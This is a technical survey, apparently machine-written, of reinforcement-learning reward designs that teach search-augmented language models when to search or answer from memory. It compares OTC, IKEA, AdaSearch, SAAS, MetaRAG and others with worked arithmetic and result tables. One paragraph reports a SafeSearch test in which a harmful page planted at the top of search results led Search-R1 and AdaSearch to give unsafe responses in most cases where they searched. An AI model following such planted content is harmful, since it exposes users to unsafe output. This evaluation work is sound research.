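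Suppose the search token has a probability of 0.6 but only 6 of the 30 similar questions (0.2) favoured Wikipedia. The product is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, below the threshold of 0.2 used for two of the three models, so the model answers from its own knowledge. One weakness is that the stored questions come from the training set. The model saw their answers during fine-tuning, so it may appear to know more than it would on new questions.

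Wu, Gu and colleagues also found that the label depends on whether the model first writes out what it knows about the subject, as their model does before answering. When they allowed this step in making the original labels, the preferred source changed from Wikipedia to the model's own knowledge in 16.4–38.8% of cases, depending on the model. Some failures that Adapt-LLM would label "search needed" may therefore come from asking the model to answer immediately.

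### Tests on newer models

Self-Routing RAG outperformed the strongest competing method that also skips some searches by 8.5% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, 2.1% with Phi-3.5-mini and 4.7% with Qwen2.5-7B, while making 26%, 40% and 21% fewer searches, respectively. DeepRAG also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, and Lin and colleagues got useful decisions from a supervised variant of AdaSearch on two 3-billion-parameter models. Learned search tokens therefore still work on models released after Llama-2, at least up to 8 billion parameters, when the labels come from the model itself.

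The original Self-RAG is now mainly a teaching example and a baseline. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues uses it to introduce adaptive retrieval. *L-RAG* (2026) points out that it requires fine-tuning on specially annotated data, so developers can't add it to an existing model without further training. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) describes it as a state-of-the-art baseline but compares against the version built on Llama-2-7B. Much of a new method's lead over that version may come from a newer base model.

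A fair test of the labels would be to train two copies of the same current model on the same questions, one with a critic's labels and one with labels from the model's own failures. Neither Labruna and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues included Self-RAG in their main comparisons, so the case for using the model's own failures is based more on reasoning about the labels than on direct measurement.

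## Charging the model for each search call

Reinforcement learning can reduce searching without labels for individual questions. The developer subtracts a small amount from the reward for each search call, and training compares attempts that searched with attempts that didn't. These comparisons use the model's latest rollouts, so they don't go out of date as labels do. The simplest call penalty is

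$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda n & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where n is the number of search calls and λ is the price of each one. If λ is 0.05, a correct closed-book answer earns 1, a correct answer after one search earns 0.95, and a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not the model searched.

The penalty applies only to correct answers because otherwise it would discourage searching on the hardest questions. Suppose the model gets a question wrong in all eight rollouts, four of which searched once. If each search lowered the reward by 0.05, the rollouts that didn't search would get 0 and those that did would get −0.05. GRPO would turn these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so the model would learn to stop searching before it had found a query that works. When every wrong answer earns 0, the model learns nothing from this group.

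Even with this restriction, a penalty can discourage a useful search. If the model is right with probability p from memory and s after n searches, searching earns more on average only if

$$s\,(1 - \lambda n) > p$$

Suppose one search raises accuracy from 55% to 60%. With λ = 0.10, the average reward for searching is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, which is less than the 0.55 for answering from memory. If a gain of 2 percentage points is enough to justify a search, the model should search here, and setting λ to 0.02 would have allowed this. The penalty discourages searching even more on questions that need several searches. If four searches raise accuracy from 30% to 45%, the average reward with λ = 0.10 is only 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, compared with 0.30 for answering from memory.

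### Comparing with the fewest calls that worked

A fixed penalty for each search call is the same for four wasted searches as for four necessary ones. Three methods from 2025 therefore compare the number of calls in each rollout with the fewest that produced a correct answer.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, assume that each model needs some minimum number of tool calls, possibly zero, to answer a given question correctly. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by a coefficient that favours rollouts with fewer calls. Nobody knows the true minimum, so the method uses the fewest calls in any correct rollout in the group, as Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CARE-PO*.

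OTC reduced tool calls by up to 73.1% and raised "tool productivity", the ratio of correct answers to calls, by up to 229.4%. Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary training, but it seems to have fallen in at least one experiment. Cutting calls by 73.1% with no change in accuracy would raise productivity by 272%, more than the reported maximum. If both maxima cover the same experiments, accuracy fell by at least 11% in relative terms in the experiment with the largest cut in calls.

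*AdaTIR* (2026), which compares OTC with its own method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, also reports that OTC loses accuracy, in one case 14.2% of its exact-match score. The comparison may not be fair, however, because the main text limits every method to one call, but a note to the results puts OTC's limit at three.

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher++*, pay a bonus instead of charging a penalty. Only the correct rollouts with the fewest searches receive it, and its size is

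$$\text{bonus} = \min(2\sigma^2, \eta)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the number of searches across the group and η is a cap. If all eight rollouts are correct and half of them searched once, σ² is 0.25. A correct closed-book answer then earns up to 1.5, and a correct answer after a search earns 1. With a bonus of that size, a search pays only if it makes a correct answer at least 1.5 times as likely.

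The resulting 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 42.9% fewer searches than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and scored up to 4.3% higher than a strong baseline. Some of the drop in searches may be due to memorisation rather than the bonus, because Song and colleagues also trained the model to remember the facts it found. They did this by having another model rewrite successful rollouts as reasoning without a search.

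Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, keep a record for each training question of the fewest searches that have ever led to a good answer. Their reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R = 0.5\,\text{F1} + 0.5\,e^{-0.75\max(0,\,m-n)}$$

Here F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, m is the number of searches in the rollout and n is the record. The second term is zero if F1 is below 0.8. If the record is one search, a perfect answer earns 1 after one search, 0.74 after two and 0.61 after three.

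This is a heavy penalty, and a lucky guess can make it apply to searches the model needs. Lan and colleagues ran 12 rollouts per question in each of 10 passes through the data, for a total of 120. If half of those rollouts answered from memory and each had a 2% chance of being right, there would be a 70% chance of at least one lucky success. The record would then be zero searches for the rest of training. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time from memory and 90% of the time with one search. Searching would still earn only about 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.66, less than the 0.70 for not searching.

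LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, with similar accuracy on average. But its training prompt also included a successful example and written advice that a language model drew from earlier good and bad rollouts. A test on HotpotQA separates the effects.

| Training | Answer F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no advice or example | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| Penalty only | 49.3 | 1.03 |
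| Advice and example only | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| Both (LightSearcher) | 54.1 | 1.62 |

The penalty alone halved the number of searches and lowered F1 by two points. When combined with the advice and example, it removed fewer searches and barely lowered F1.

### What group averaging does to a small penalty

Because GRPO scores each rollout against its group, the effect of a penalty depends on the other rollouts.

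Take a group of eight rollouts with λ = 0.05. If all eight are correct and half of them searched once, the rewards are 1 and 0.95. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025, so the advantages are +1 without a search and −1 with one. Reducing λ brings the rewards closer together, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. (The small safety floor under the standard deviation matters only when λ is tiny.)

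Now suppose two rollouts are correct without a search, two are correct after one search and four are wrong. The mean reward is 0.4875 and the standard deviation is 0.488, almost all of which comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. The two kinds of correct rollout have advantages of 1.05 and 0.95, a difference of only 0.10.

| λ | All correct: no search | All correct: one search | Half wrong: correct, no search | Half wrong: correct, one search | Half wrong: wrong |
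|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.01 | +0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.05 | +0.95 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 |

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that a mild penalty washes out when developers add it to the accuracy reward. They write the combined reward as R_acc + αR_tool and show that for small α

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i^{\text{acc}} - \mathrm{mean}(R^{\text{acc}})}{\sigma_{\text{acc}}} + O(\alpha)$$

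where σ_acc is the standard deviation of the accuracy rewards and O(α) stands for terms that shrink in proportion to α.

In the table, for groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, reducing λ from 0.20 to 0.01 cuts the difference between the two kinds of correct rollout from 0.44 to 0.02. But the formula divides by σ_acc, which is zero when every answer is correct. In that case α cancels out, and the number of calls determines the whole advantage. These groups come mostly from easy questions, where over-search is most likely.

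In Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, subtracting a small amount from the reward for each tool call in a correct attempt removed most of the calls. Yan and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that combined rewards "fundamentally fail" to curb unneeded tool use.

An all-correct group is useful only if its rollouts differ in how many searches they make. If the model searches once in all eight, every reward is 0.95 and every advantage is zero. An agent that already searches on every question, as Search-R1 did, would therefore learn very little from a penalty. The penalty works better if some rollouts still answer from memory.

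The same amplification can discourage searches even when their benefit outweighs the penalty. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with one search, and four of the eight rollouts in each group search. With λ = 0.05, the average reward is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 with searching and 0.80 without it. But all eight rollouts are correct in 0.8⁴ × 0.95⁴ = 33% of groups, and in those groups the normalised advantage of the closed-book rollouts is higher by 2. Searching does better on average in the remaining groups, but by much less. Averaged over all possible groups, the closed-book rollouts lead by 0.35, so training pushes the model away from a worthwhile search. Making λ almost zero reduces that lead only to 0.28.

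The problem arises because ordinary GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation. On questions the model always gets right, this magnifies any small, consistent difference in reward, including a judge's bonus for answers with sources. Song and colleagues instead normalize over a whole batch of questions, which nearly always contains both right and wrong answers, so a small difference in reward stays small even on those questions.

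### Discarding questions the model always gets right

Some training recipes drop questions that the model always answers correctly, because an accuracy reward provides no training signal on them. When the reward also penalizes search calls, dropping these questions can remove the strongest signal against unnecessary searching.

Yan and colleagues did this when they prepared their training data. They sampled eight attempts at each question and kept only the questions with at least one success and one failure. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, it has a 43% chance of getting all eight attempts right, and if it gets the question right 99% of the time, it has a 92% chance. The filter therefore removed most of the questions on which even a tiny penalty would have had its full effect. Some of the remaining questions could still produce all-correct groups as the model improved.

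Filtering groups by total reward does less damage than filtering by correctness alone. If every rollout in a group is correct but only some searched, the group still has rewards of 1 and 0.95, so the filter would keep it. In the mathematics experiments in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026), the filter removed groups without "effective reward variation". With a call penalty, it matters whether this means variation in correctness alone or in the total reward.

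### Separate advantages for accuracy and efficiency

Yan and colleagues' solution, HDPO, computes two advantages for each rollout. The accuracy advantage compares all rollouts in a group, as usual. For the efficiency advantage, a correct rollout with T tool calls scores 1/(T + 1) and is compared only with other correct rollouts. If fewer than two rollouts in the group are correct, every efficiency advantage is zero. The training loss weights accuracy at 1 and efficiency at 0.15.

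In the group with four wrong answers, the accuracy advantage is +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Among the four correct rollouts, those without a search have an efficiency score of 1 and an advantage of +1, while those with a search have a score of 0.5 and an advantage of −1. The weighted totals are 1.15 for a correct answer without a search, 0.85 for a correct answer after a search, and −1 for a wrong answer. In the all-correct group, the accuracy advantage is zero, so the totals are +0.15 without a search and −0.15 after one.

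| | One reward, λ = 0.05 | HDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book lead over searching, all correct | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Closed-book lead over searching among correct rollouts, half wrong | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average lead of searching when it raises accuracy from 80% to 95% | −0.35 | +0.13 |

HDPO strengthens the penalty in mixed groups, as Yan and colleagues intended. It also weakens the penalty in all-correct groups, which may be just as important. In the last row, HDPO encourages a worthwhile search that the single reward discourages.

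Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They report that it used tools 2% of the time, compared with 98% after ordinary GRPO. Accuracy also improved, rising from 51.0% to 54.1% on CharXiv, a test of reasoning about scientific charts. Raising the efficiency weight from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered the CharXiv score to 51.5%, so the weight still needs tuning.

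The large drop from 98% to 2% is weak evidence about factual search. Metis can search for text or images and run Python code to crop or enlarge a picture, and many of the test questions ask about something already visible in the picture. When asked about a singer's birthplace, the model has nothing similar to inspect.

Yan and colleagues also didn't test the claim that mild penalties have little effect. They compared HDPO with GRPO without any penalty, but not with GRPO using a combined reward. HDPO did better on these tasks, but that doesn't show that separating the advantages was necessary.

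Yuan and colleagues did test combined rewards. They were worried about a different problem, in which a strong efficiency signal overturns the correctness signal. Suppose a correct rollout has an accuracy advantage of +0.58 and an efficiency advantage of −1.5 because it made many calls. Adding them gives −0.92, so training discourages a correct answer. Their method, PAPO, adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When they conflict, it uses

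$$A = A_{\text{acc}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{eff}}|}{|A_{\text{acc}}| + \epsilon}\right)\right]$$

where ε is a tiny constant. The bracket is always between 0 and 1, so the efficiency advantage can shrink the accuracy advantage but can't reverse it. In the example, the result is slightly above zero. GRPO then normalizes the results again, which can change their signs, but a correct rollout still ranks above a wrong one.

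They trained Qwen3-8B on When2Tool, a collection of 18 environments in which some tasks need a tool and others don't.

| Training | Correct | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 1.40 |
| GRPO, combined reward | 87.7% | 0.33 |
| GRPO with PAPO | 89.9% | 0.33 |
| PPO, combined reward | 86.3% | 0.37 |
| PPO with PAPO | 88.9% | 0.56 |

The combined reward cut calls by more than three-quarters under GRPO. On tasks of medium difficulty, though, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.0% as calls fell from 1.41 to 0.16. PAPO improved accuracy under GRPO without increasing calls, but under PPO it kept more calls.

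During training, the number of calls dropped quickly under every method, while accuracy improved more slowly and sometimes fell. This is probably because a model can stop calling tools by changing one general behavior, but needs many separate skills to answer correctly. A developer who tracks only the call count could therefore think that training has succeeded long before the model has learned which calls to keep.

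PAPO also has a gap when all the answers in a group are wrong. Every accuracy advantage is then zero, and the formula keeps the efficiency advantage unchanged. Because Yuan and colleagues give efficiency credit to wrong answers too, the rollouts with the fewest calls would receive the highest advantages, which is the problem that restricting the penalty to correct answers was meant to prevent. Filtering out groups with no variation in correctness would fix this, but would also discard the all-correct groups.

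### Keeping the searches that find evidence

Two later papers trained OTC on longer tasks and compared it with their own methods. *CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and HLE-Verified, a corrected set of expert-level questions. Ye and colleagues used GAIA, whose tasks often require several tools.

| Test | Training | Correct | Calls or turns per question |
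|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Outcome reward | 36.2% | 31.0 |
| | OTC | 29.4% | 21.2 |
| | CRISP | 35.7% | 26.3 |
| HLE-Verified | Outcome reward | 33.0% | 9.9 |
| | OTC | 31.9% | 4.6 |
| | CRISP | 33.4% | 6.6 |
| GAIA, 9B model | None | 40.2% | 8.3 |
| | OTC | 40.6% | 5.0 |
| | CARE-PO, low effort | 39.8% | 3.4 |
| | CARE-PO, high effort | 43.8% | 4.4 |
| GAIA, 27B model | None | 51.3% | 10.7 |
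| | OTC | 52.1% | 5.6 |
| | CARE-PO, low effort | 57.4% | 5.2 |
| | CARE-PO, high effort | 54.7% | 6.1 |

OTC lost nearly seven points on BrowseComp, where a correct answer usually takes many steps. On GAIA, it halved the 27-billion-parameter model's calls without losing accuracy, but that result comes from a checkpoint Ye and colleagues saved before training went wrong. After step 300, the model's calls fell to 0.01 per rollout, and its success rate fell too. This also happened in a longer run, but not with the smaller models. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that aggressive penalties can make training unstable and lower final performance.

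Such a collapse is hard to reverse. Once every rollout answers without searching, training provides no evidence that searching would have worked better. OTC's target also moves with the model. As the shortest correct rollout gets shorter, every longer one looks more wasteful.

CARE-PO fixes the target before training. A judge model reads a successful attempt at each task, estimates how many calls were essential, and lists the evidence they found. That number becomes the task's budget, B. The reward for a correct answer is

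$$R = 1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big), \qquad u = \frac{\text{calls}}{B} + (1 - \text{share of evidence found})$$

An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer can get partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than one that ends in a correct answer. CARE-PO also adds the original successful attempt to each group so that every group includes some searching.

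The user chooses the trade-off by putting a low-effort or high-effort tag in the prompt. During training, γ is 1.5 for low effort and 0.67 for high effort, so an extra call lowers the reward more under the low-effort tag. Suppose the budget is four calls and the model finds all the evidence. A correct answer after six calls earns 0.68 at low effort and 0.84 at high effort, while one after two calls earns 1.32 and 1.16. After four calls, the reward is 1 at either level. The same weights can therefore serve users who want fewer calls and users who will accept more.

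The tags controlled the number of calls, but they controlled accuracy less reliably, since the 27-billion-parameter model was more accurate at low effort than at high effort. The success rates don't show that the efficiency reward improved accuracy, because Ye and colleagues compared CARE-PO with untrained models rather than models trained for accuracy alone. On four sets of questions that mostly need two facts, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than its untrained version at both effort settings. On one of these sets, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort.

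On GAIA, 58.5% of the reduction in search calls for the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort came from attempts that had previously run to the limit of 20 calls. Almost all of those attempts had ended in a wrong answer. A judge model classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

CARE-PO is poorly suited to teaching a model to answer from memory. A correct answer given without searching finds none of the listed evidence, so u is 1 and the reward is 1, the same as for using the whole budget. With a budget of four, finding all the evidence in two searches earns 1.32 at low effort, so the model gets more for looking up the answer than for recalling it. This protects against lucky guesses and helps prevent collapse, but it also rewards unnecessary searches for facts the model already knows. The training tasks had budgets of three to five calls, so few of them would have tested whether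 the model could skip searching altogether.

CRISP looks at what each step contributed. A large Qwen model worked backwards through finished attempts and marked the steps that supplied evidence for the answer. Mo and colleagues then trained a smaller model to make the same judgements during reinforcement learning. With K useful steps and T redundant ones, a correct rollout earns

$$R = 1 + 0.1 \times \frac{K}{K + 0.7\,T}$$

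An answer with two useful steps and one redundant step scores 1.074, while an answer with only useful steps scores 1.1 regardless of how many it has. A long search can therefore score as well as a short one. The formula evaluates to 0/0 for an answer given without searching, so CRISP needs an extra rule before it can teach a model when not to search.

On BrowseComp, CRISP took 15.1% fewer turns than ordinary reinforcement learning and scored half a point lower. With about 260 test questions, that difference in score could easily be chance. Mo and colleagues also checked whether the steps marked as useful mattered. They removed the final answers from 100 attempts and let the model continue from different parts of its earlier work. It got 35% right with all the steps, 33% with only the useful ones and 27% with only the redundant ones. This order is what we would expect if CRISP marks the right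 steps as useful, but 100 questions are too few to be confident in the six-point gap between useful and redundant steps.

The CRISP model also kept its searches short after the efficiency reward was removed. When Mo and colleagues continued training on HLE-Verified with only an outcome reward, it still averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 10.2 for the model that had never had an efficiency reward, and their accuracy was almost the same. An outcome reward does little to bring back calls that don't improve a model's answers, so developers may need a call penalty for only part of training.

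## Rewarding searches according to what the model knows

A call penalty reduces the reward by the same amount for every search, whether the model looks up Claude Shannon's birth date or a fact it has never seen. Several methods instead make the reward depend on whether the model could have answered without searching.

### IKEA

IKEA, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this without labelling any questions. It pays more for a correct answer that took fewer searches, and it pays a little for searching when the answer is wrong. With a limit of three searches, the reward is

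$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is broken} \\ 1 + b\,(1 - n/3) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.05 & \text{if it is wrong and } n > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

where n is the number of searches and b is the largest possible bonus. IKEA's designers set b to 0.6. Lin and colleagues used 0.2 when they tested the method, and describe that as the original value.

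| Answer | Searches | Reward, b = 0.6 | Reward, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Correct | 1 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Correct | 2 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Correct | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 or more | 0.05 | 0.05 |

GRPO magnifies the 0.05 bonus, small as it is. Suppose all eight rollouts get a question wrong and half of them searched. The rollouts that searched get a reward of 0.05 and those that guessed get 0, so the advantages are +1 for searching and −1 for guessing. On questions the model always gets right, the bonus pushes it away from searching, just as a call penalty does.

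An experiment without the 0.05 suggests that it improves accuracy. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model's searches fell from 1.07 to 0.89 per question, and its average exact match fell from 48.4% to 43.2%. The true drop in exact match is probably smaller, because one of the eight scores behind the 43.2% appears as 0.21 while the rest are percentages. Reading it as 21% gives an average of about 45.8%.

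The same model, however, didn't learn when to skip a search. It learned to stop after one, averaging 1.00 searches on easy questions from Natural Questions and 1.02 on hard ones. A question counted as easy if the untrained model answered it correctly at least once in several closed-book attempts. The 7-billion-parameter version did better, averaging 0.59 searches on easy questions and 0.89 on hard ones. Too little training may explain the smaller model's result. When Lin and colleagues used the original training settings, IKEA recognised only 8% of the questions it could answer from memory. With a higher learning rate and more passes through the data, it recognised more than half.

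The mix of training questions also affects how often a model searches. IKEA's training set had equal numbers of easy and hard questions. A model trained only on easy questions averaged less than one search per hard question, and a model trained only on hard questions averaged more than one search per easy question. These models partly learn a general habit of searching more or less, which they apply even to questions where it doesn't fit.

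IKEA's reward for searching on failed questions also applies to questions that no search can answer. On the "universally unknown" questions mentioned earlier, it searched 97.0% of the time, while a model trained with a plain call penalty searched 43.3% of the time. When every rollout in a group is wrong, *BAPO* (2026) instead rewards the rollouts that answered "I don't know". It can switch this reward off during training, depending partly on how often the model already gives that answer. Otherwise the model could learn to give up on questions that a better query would have solved.

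### Decision Shaping

Lin and colleagues designed Decision Shaping as a baseline for their own method. It uses a solve-rate label for each question and pays a bonus α when the model's choice matches the label:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + \alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{choice matches label}]$$

Each indicator is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. They set α to 0.5 and made the labels with the untrained model, using a solve-rate threshold of 0.5.

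The model had a solve rate of 3/8 on the earlier question about the Curious perfume, so the label is "search needed". A correct answer to this question earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, with a bonus of 0.5 if the model searched. On a question labeled "search not needed", the model gets the bonus for answering without a search instead, even if the answer is wrong.

With a bonus of 0.5, a model can almost never get a higher reward by going against the label. If p is the chance of a correct answer from memory and s is the chance with a search, searching on a "search not needed" question gives a higher average reward only if s is greater than p + 0.5. A model that gets such a question right 50% of the time from memory and 95% of the time with a search would average a reward of 1.0 from memory and 0.95 from searching. Training would discourage the search even though it nearly doubles accuracy.

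The results fit this arithmetic. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.0, the model's search decisions matched the labels better (F1 rose from 49.5 to 51.3 to 52.5), but its answers got worse (exact match fell from 36.2% to 34.1% to 33.8%).

### AdaSearch

Lin and colleagues' main method, AdaSearch, trains the model to answer questions separately from training it to decide whether to search. Neither part needs a penalty for search calls or a bonus.

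In the first stage, the model attempts each training question under two prompts. Under one, it reasons and answers without a search tool, and under the other, it can search up to three times. Each question gets ten closed-book rollouts and five search rollouts, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. GRPO treats the two sets as separate groups, so it never compares a search rollout with a closed-book one. The model gets better at both recalling facts and finding them, but this stage doesn't train it to prefer one over the other.

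The second stage starts by labeling questions based on the first-stage model's solve rate. "Yes" means the model can answer from memory, and "no" means it needs to search. In response to a third prompt, the model then reasons about whether it knows enough to answer and finishes with "yes" or "no". The reward is 1 if this final word matches the label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model outputs "yes" in four rollouts on the Curious question and "no" in a fifth. The label is "no", so the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct judgement gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one gets −0.5.

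The trained model answers a new question in two steps. It first gets the decision prompt and writes its reasoning and verdict. The software then gives the model the closed-book prompt if the verdict is "yes", or the search prompt if it is "no". The second step starts afresh, without the reasoning from the first.

This makes the decision visible, which helps anyone who wants to know why a model didn't look something up. But LLM judges found explicit reasoning about the model's own knowledge, with a clear verdict, in only 44–48% of AdaSearch's attempts, compared with about 7% of Search-R1's.

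AdaSearch also makes only one decision per question about whether to search, which is rather coarse. A model that can recall Britney Spears's birthplace but not the singer behind Curious should search only to identify the singer. But AdaSearch can only send the whole question to the search prompt, where the reward doesn't discourage a second or third search.

### How the methods compare

Lin and colleagues trained each method on two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using 8,192 questions balanced between easy and hard for each model. "Naive Shaping" is the plain call penalty with λ = 0.05. The table shows percentages averaged over seven benchmarks, with Qwen first and Llama second in each cell. Precision is the share of answers given from memory that were right, and recall is the share of questions the model could answer from memory that it did answer that way.

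| Method | Exact match (Qwen / Llama) | Search-decision F1 (Qwen / Llama) | Precision (Qwen / Llama) | Recall (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1 / 40.7 | 0.1 / 2.1 | 39.0 / 47.3 | 0.0 / 1.1 |
| Naive Shaping | 33.2 / 36.2 | 47.3 / 53.4 | 36.1 / 41.4 | 76.8 / 79.0 |
| Decision Shaping | 34.1 / 36.6 | 51.3 / 55.8 | 42.0 / 52.1 | 70.3 / 60.5 |
| IKEA | 35.3 / 37.5 | 47.7 / 57.0 | 45.0 / 51.4 | 53.4 / 64.5 |
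| AdaSearch | 36.0 / 39.0 | 54.0 / 60.6 | 45.1 / 53.0 | 68.8 / 71.4 |

AdaSearch has the best F1 on both models but is about two points less accurate than Search-R1. It makes 34–38% fewer searches. The paper calls the avoided searches "unnecessary", but the figure includes some that would have helped.

With Qwen, AdaSearch was right only 45% of the time when it decided that it didn't need to search. If it could answer about 23% of questions from memory, as the Qwen model trained without search could, then it answered about 35% of all questions without searching and got more than half of those wrong, or roughly 19% of all questions. Yet its accuracy was only 2.1 points below Search-R1's, so a search would probably have failed on most of those questions too. Precision alone therefore exaggerates how much accuracy AdaSearch lost by not searching.

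Search-R1 averaged 1.64 searches per question on Qwen. To make the trade-off easier to judge, the next table converts searches to dollars at Anthropic's rate of $10 per 1,000 and leaves out tokens and delay.

| Method (Qwen) | Searches per question | Saved per 1,000 questions | Correct answers lost per 1,000 | Saved per lost answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Shaping | 0.77 | $8.70 | 49 | $0.18 |
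| Decision Shaping | 1.00 | $6.40 | 40 | $0.16 |
| IKEA | 0.88 | $7.60 | 28 | $0.27 |
| AdaSearch | 1.08 | $5.60 | 21 | $0.27 |

If a correct answer is worth 20 cents, only two of the four methods, AdaSearch and IKEA, are worth using. The amounts are approximate because the accuracy figures weight each benchmark equally, while the search counts weight each question equally.

On this measure AdaSearch is no better than IKEA, even though its F1 is more than six points higher. Decision Shaping with α = 0.1 also comes out at 27 cents, so its poor result in the table is partly due to tuning. With Qwen, IKEA was more accurate than AdaSearch on all three sets of single-fact questions, while AdaSearch was more accurate on all four sets that require several facts. The case for AdaSearch is stronger with Llama, where it beat IKEA by 1.5 points on average.

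AdaSearch is also less affected by bad sources, but only because it searches less often. Lin and colleagues used test cases from SafeSearch and placed a harmful page at the top of the first search results. Search-R1 gave the unsafe response in 91.7% of cases and AdaSearch in 76.7%. But Search-R1 searched in 97% of cases and AdaSearch in 80%, so each gave the unsafe response in about 95% of the cases where it searched.

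### Labels that move during training

AdaSearch makes its labels after the first stage because training changes what a model can recall. When Tang and colleagues trained a search agent, the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Labels made at step 100 would therefore have been wrong for at least 11.6% of questions by step 300.

The SAAS method makes new labels throughout training. For each question, the current model produces one group of rollouts without search and another with it. The two groups determine how searching affects the reward.

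| Result | Penalty on a correct answer |
|---|---|
| At least two correct without search | Every search |
| None correct without search, at least one correct with it | Only searches beyond the fewest that worked |
| Anything else | None |

The second row requires evidence that searching can work, which a solve-rate label doesn't. If the model fails both with and without search, the question falls in the last row and SAAS doesn't adjust the reward. SAAS therefore neither encourages the model to keep searching, as IKEA does, nor teaches it that searching is useless.

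SAAS introduces these penalties only after accuracy has stopped improving under an outcome reward. In an earlier experiment, Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty to search calls, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the number of calls fell sharply. With SAAS, searches dropped from about 2.0 to below 1.0 per question after the penalties were introduced, and answer quality dipped only briefly.

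| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Labels fixed before training | 42.8% | 1.07 |
| Penalties from the start | 40.9% | 0.95 |

(GPT-4 graded these answers, so the scores aren't comparable with exact match.)

The three-point gap between fixed and updated labels supports the worry about outdated labels, but it may be partly due to chance. Raising the threshold in the first row from two correct answers to three reduced accuracy by 2.1 points, and lowering it to one reduced accuracy by 2.7. Such small changes in the threshold seem unlikely to affect accuracy that much, so some of these differences probably reflect variation between training runs.

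Constant relabelling isn't always better. Lin and colleagues tried a version of AdaSearch that trained everything together and recomputed the labels at each step. On Qwen, it scored 35.2% exact match and 51.3 F1, both slightly below the two-stage version, and the same happened on Llama. Labels made before the model has learned to answer are best avoided, but a single round of labelling seems to be enough once its recall has settled.

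SAAS still leaves a lot of over-search. Its 7-billion-parameter model searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory. That is far below Search-R1's 82.8%, but a model simply fine-tuned on successful attempts searched on 52.5%.

### MetaRAG

Qi and colleagues' method, MetaRAG, compares what the model does at each step with the model's own estimate of whether it can answer. The method uses no labels.

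Before each step, the software proposes an action at random, either searching or answering. The model reasons about whether the proposal is appropriate and then chooses for itself. During training, a separate prompt also asks the model whether it can answer confidently, given the question and everything it has found so far. The belief score is

$$b = P(\text{yes}) - P(\text{no})$$

where the two probabilities add up to 1. A step is consistent if b is positive and the model answers, or if b is negative and it searches. The reward for the rollout is

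$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.1 \times \text{share of consistent steps} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose that in Search-R1's attempt at the Curious question, b is −0.8 at the start, −0.4 after the first search identifies Britney Spears, and +0.6 after the second search finds that she came from McComb, Mississippi. The first two searches are consistent, but a third search, for the location of McComb, is not, because the model already believes it can answer. If the model then answers with b still positive, three of its four steps are consistent and the reward is 1.075. If it had answered straight after the second search, the reward would have been 1.1.

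The belief score comes from the current model, so it can't go out of date, but it can still be wrong. If the score underestimates what the model knows, the model can search for Shannon's birth date with a negative b, find it, answer with a positive b and receive the full reward of 1.1. MetaRAG therefore discourages unneeded searches only when the belief score marks them as unneeded.

These results are for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks. GiGPO assigns credit to individual steps without using beliefs, and HiPRAG uses outside LLM judges to detect unnecessary and missing searches.

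| Training | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 2.45 |
| HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 |
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 |
| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 |
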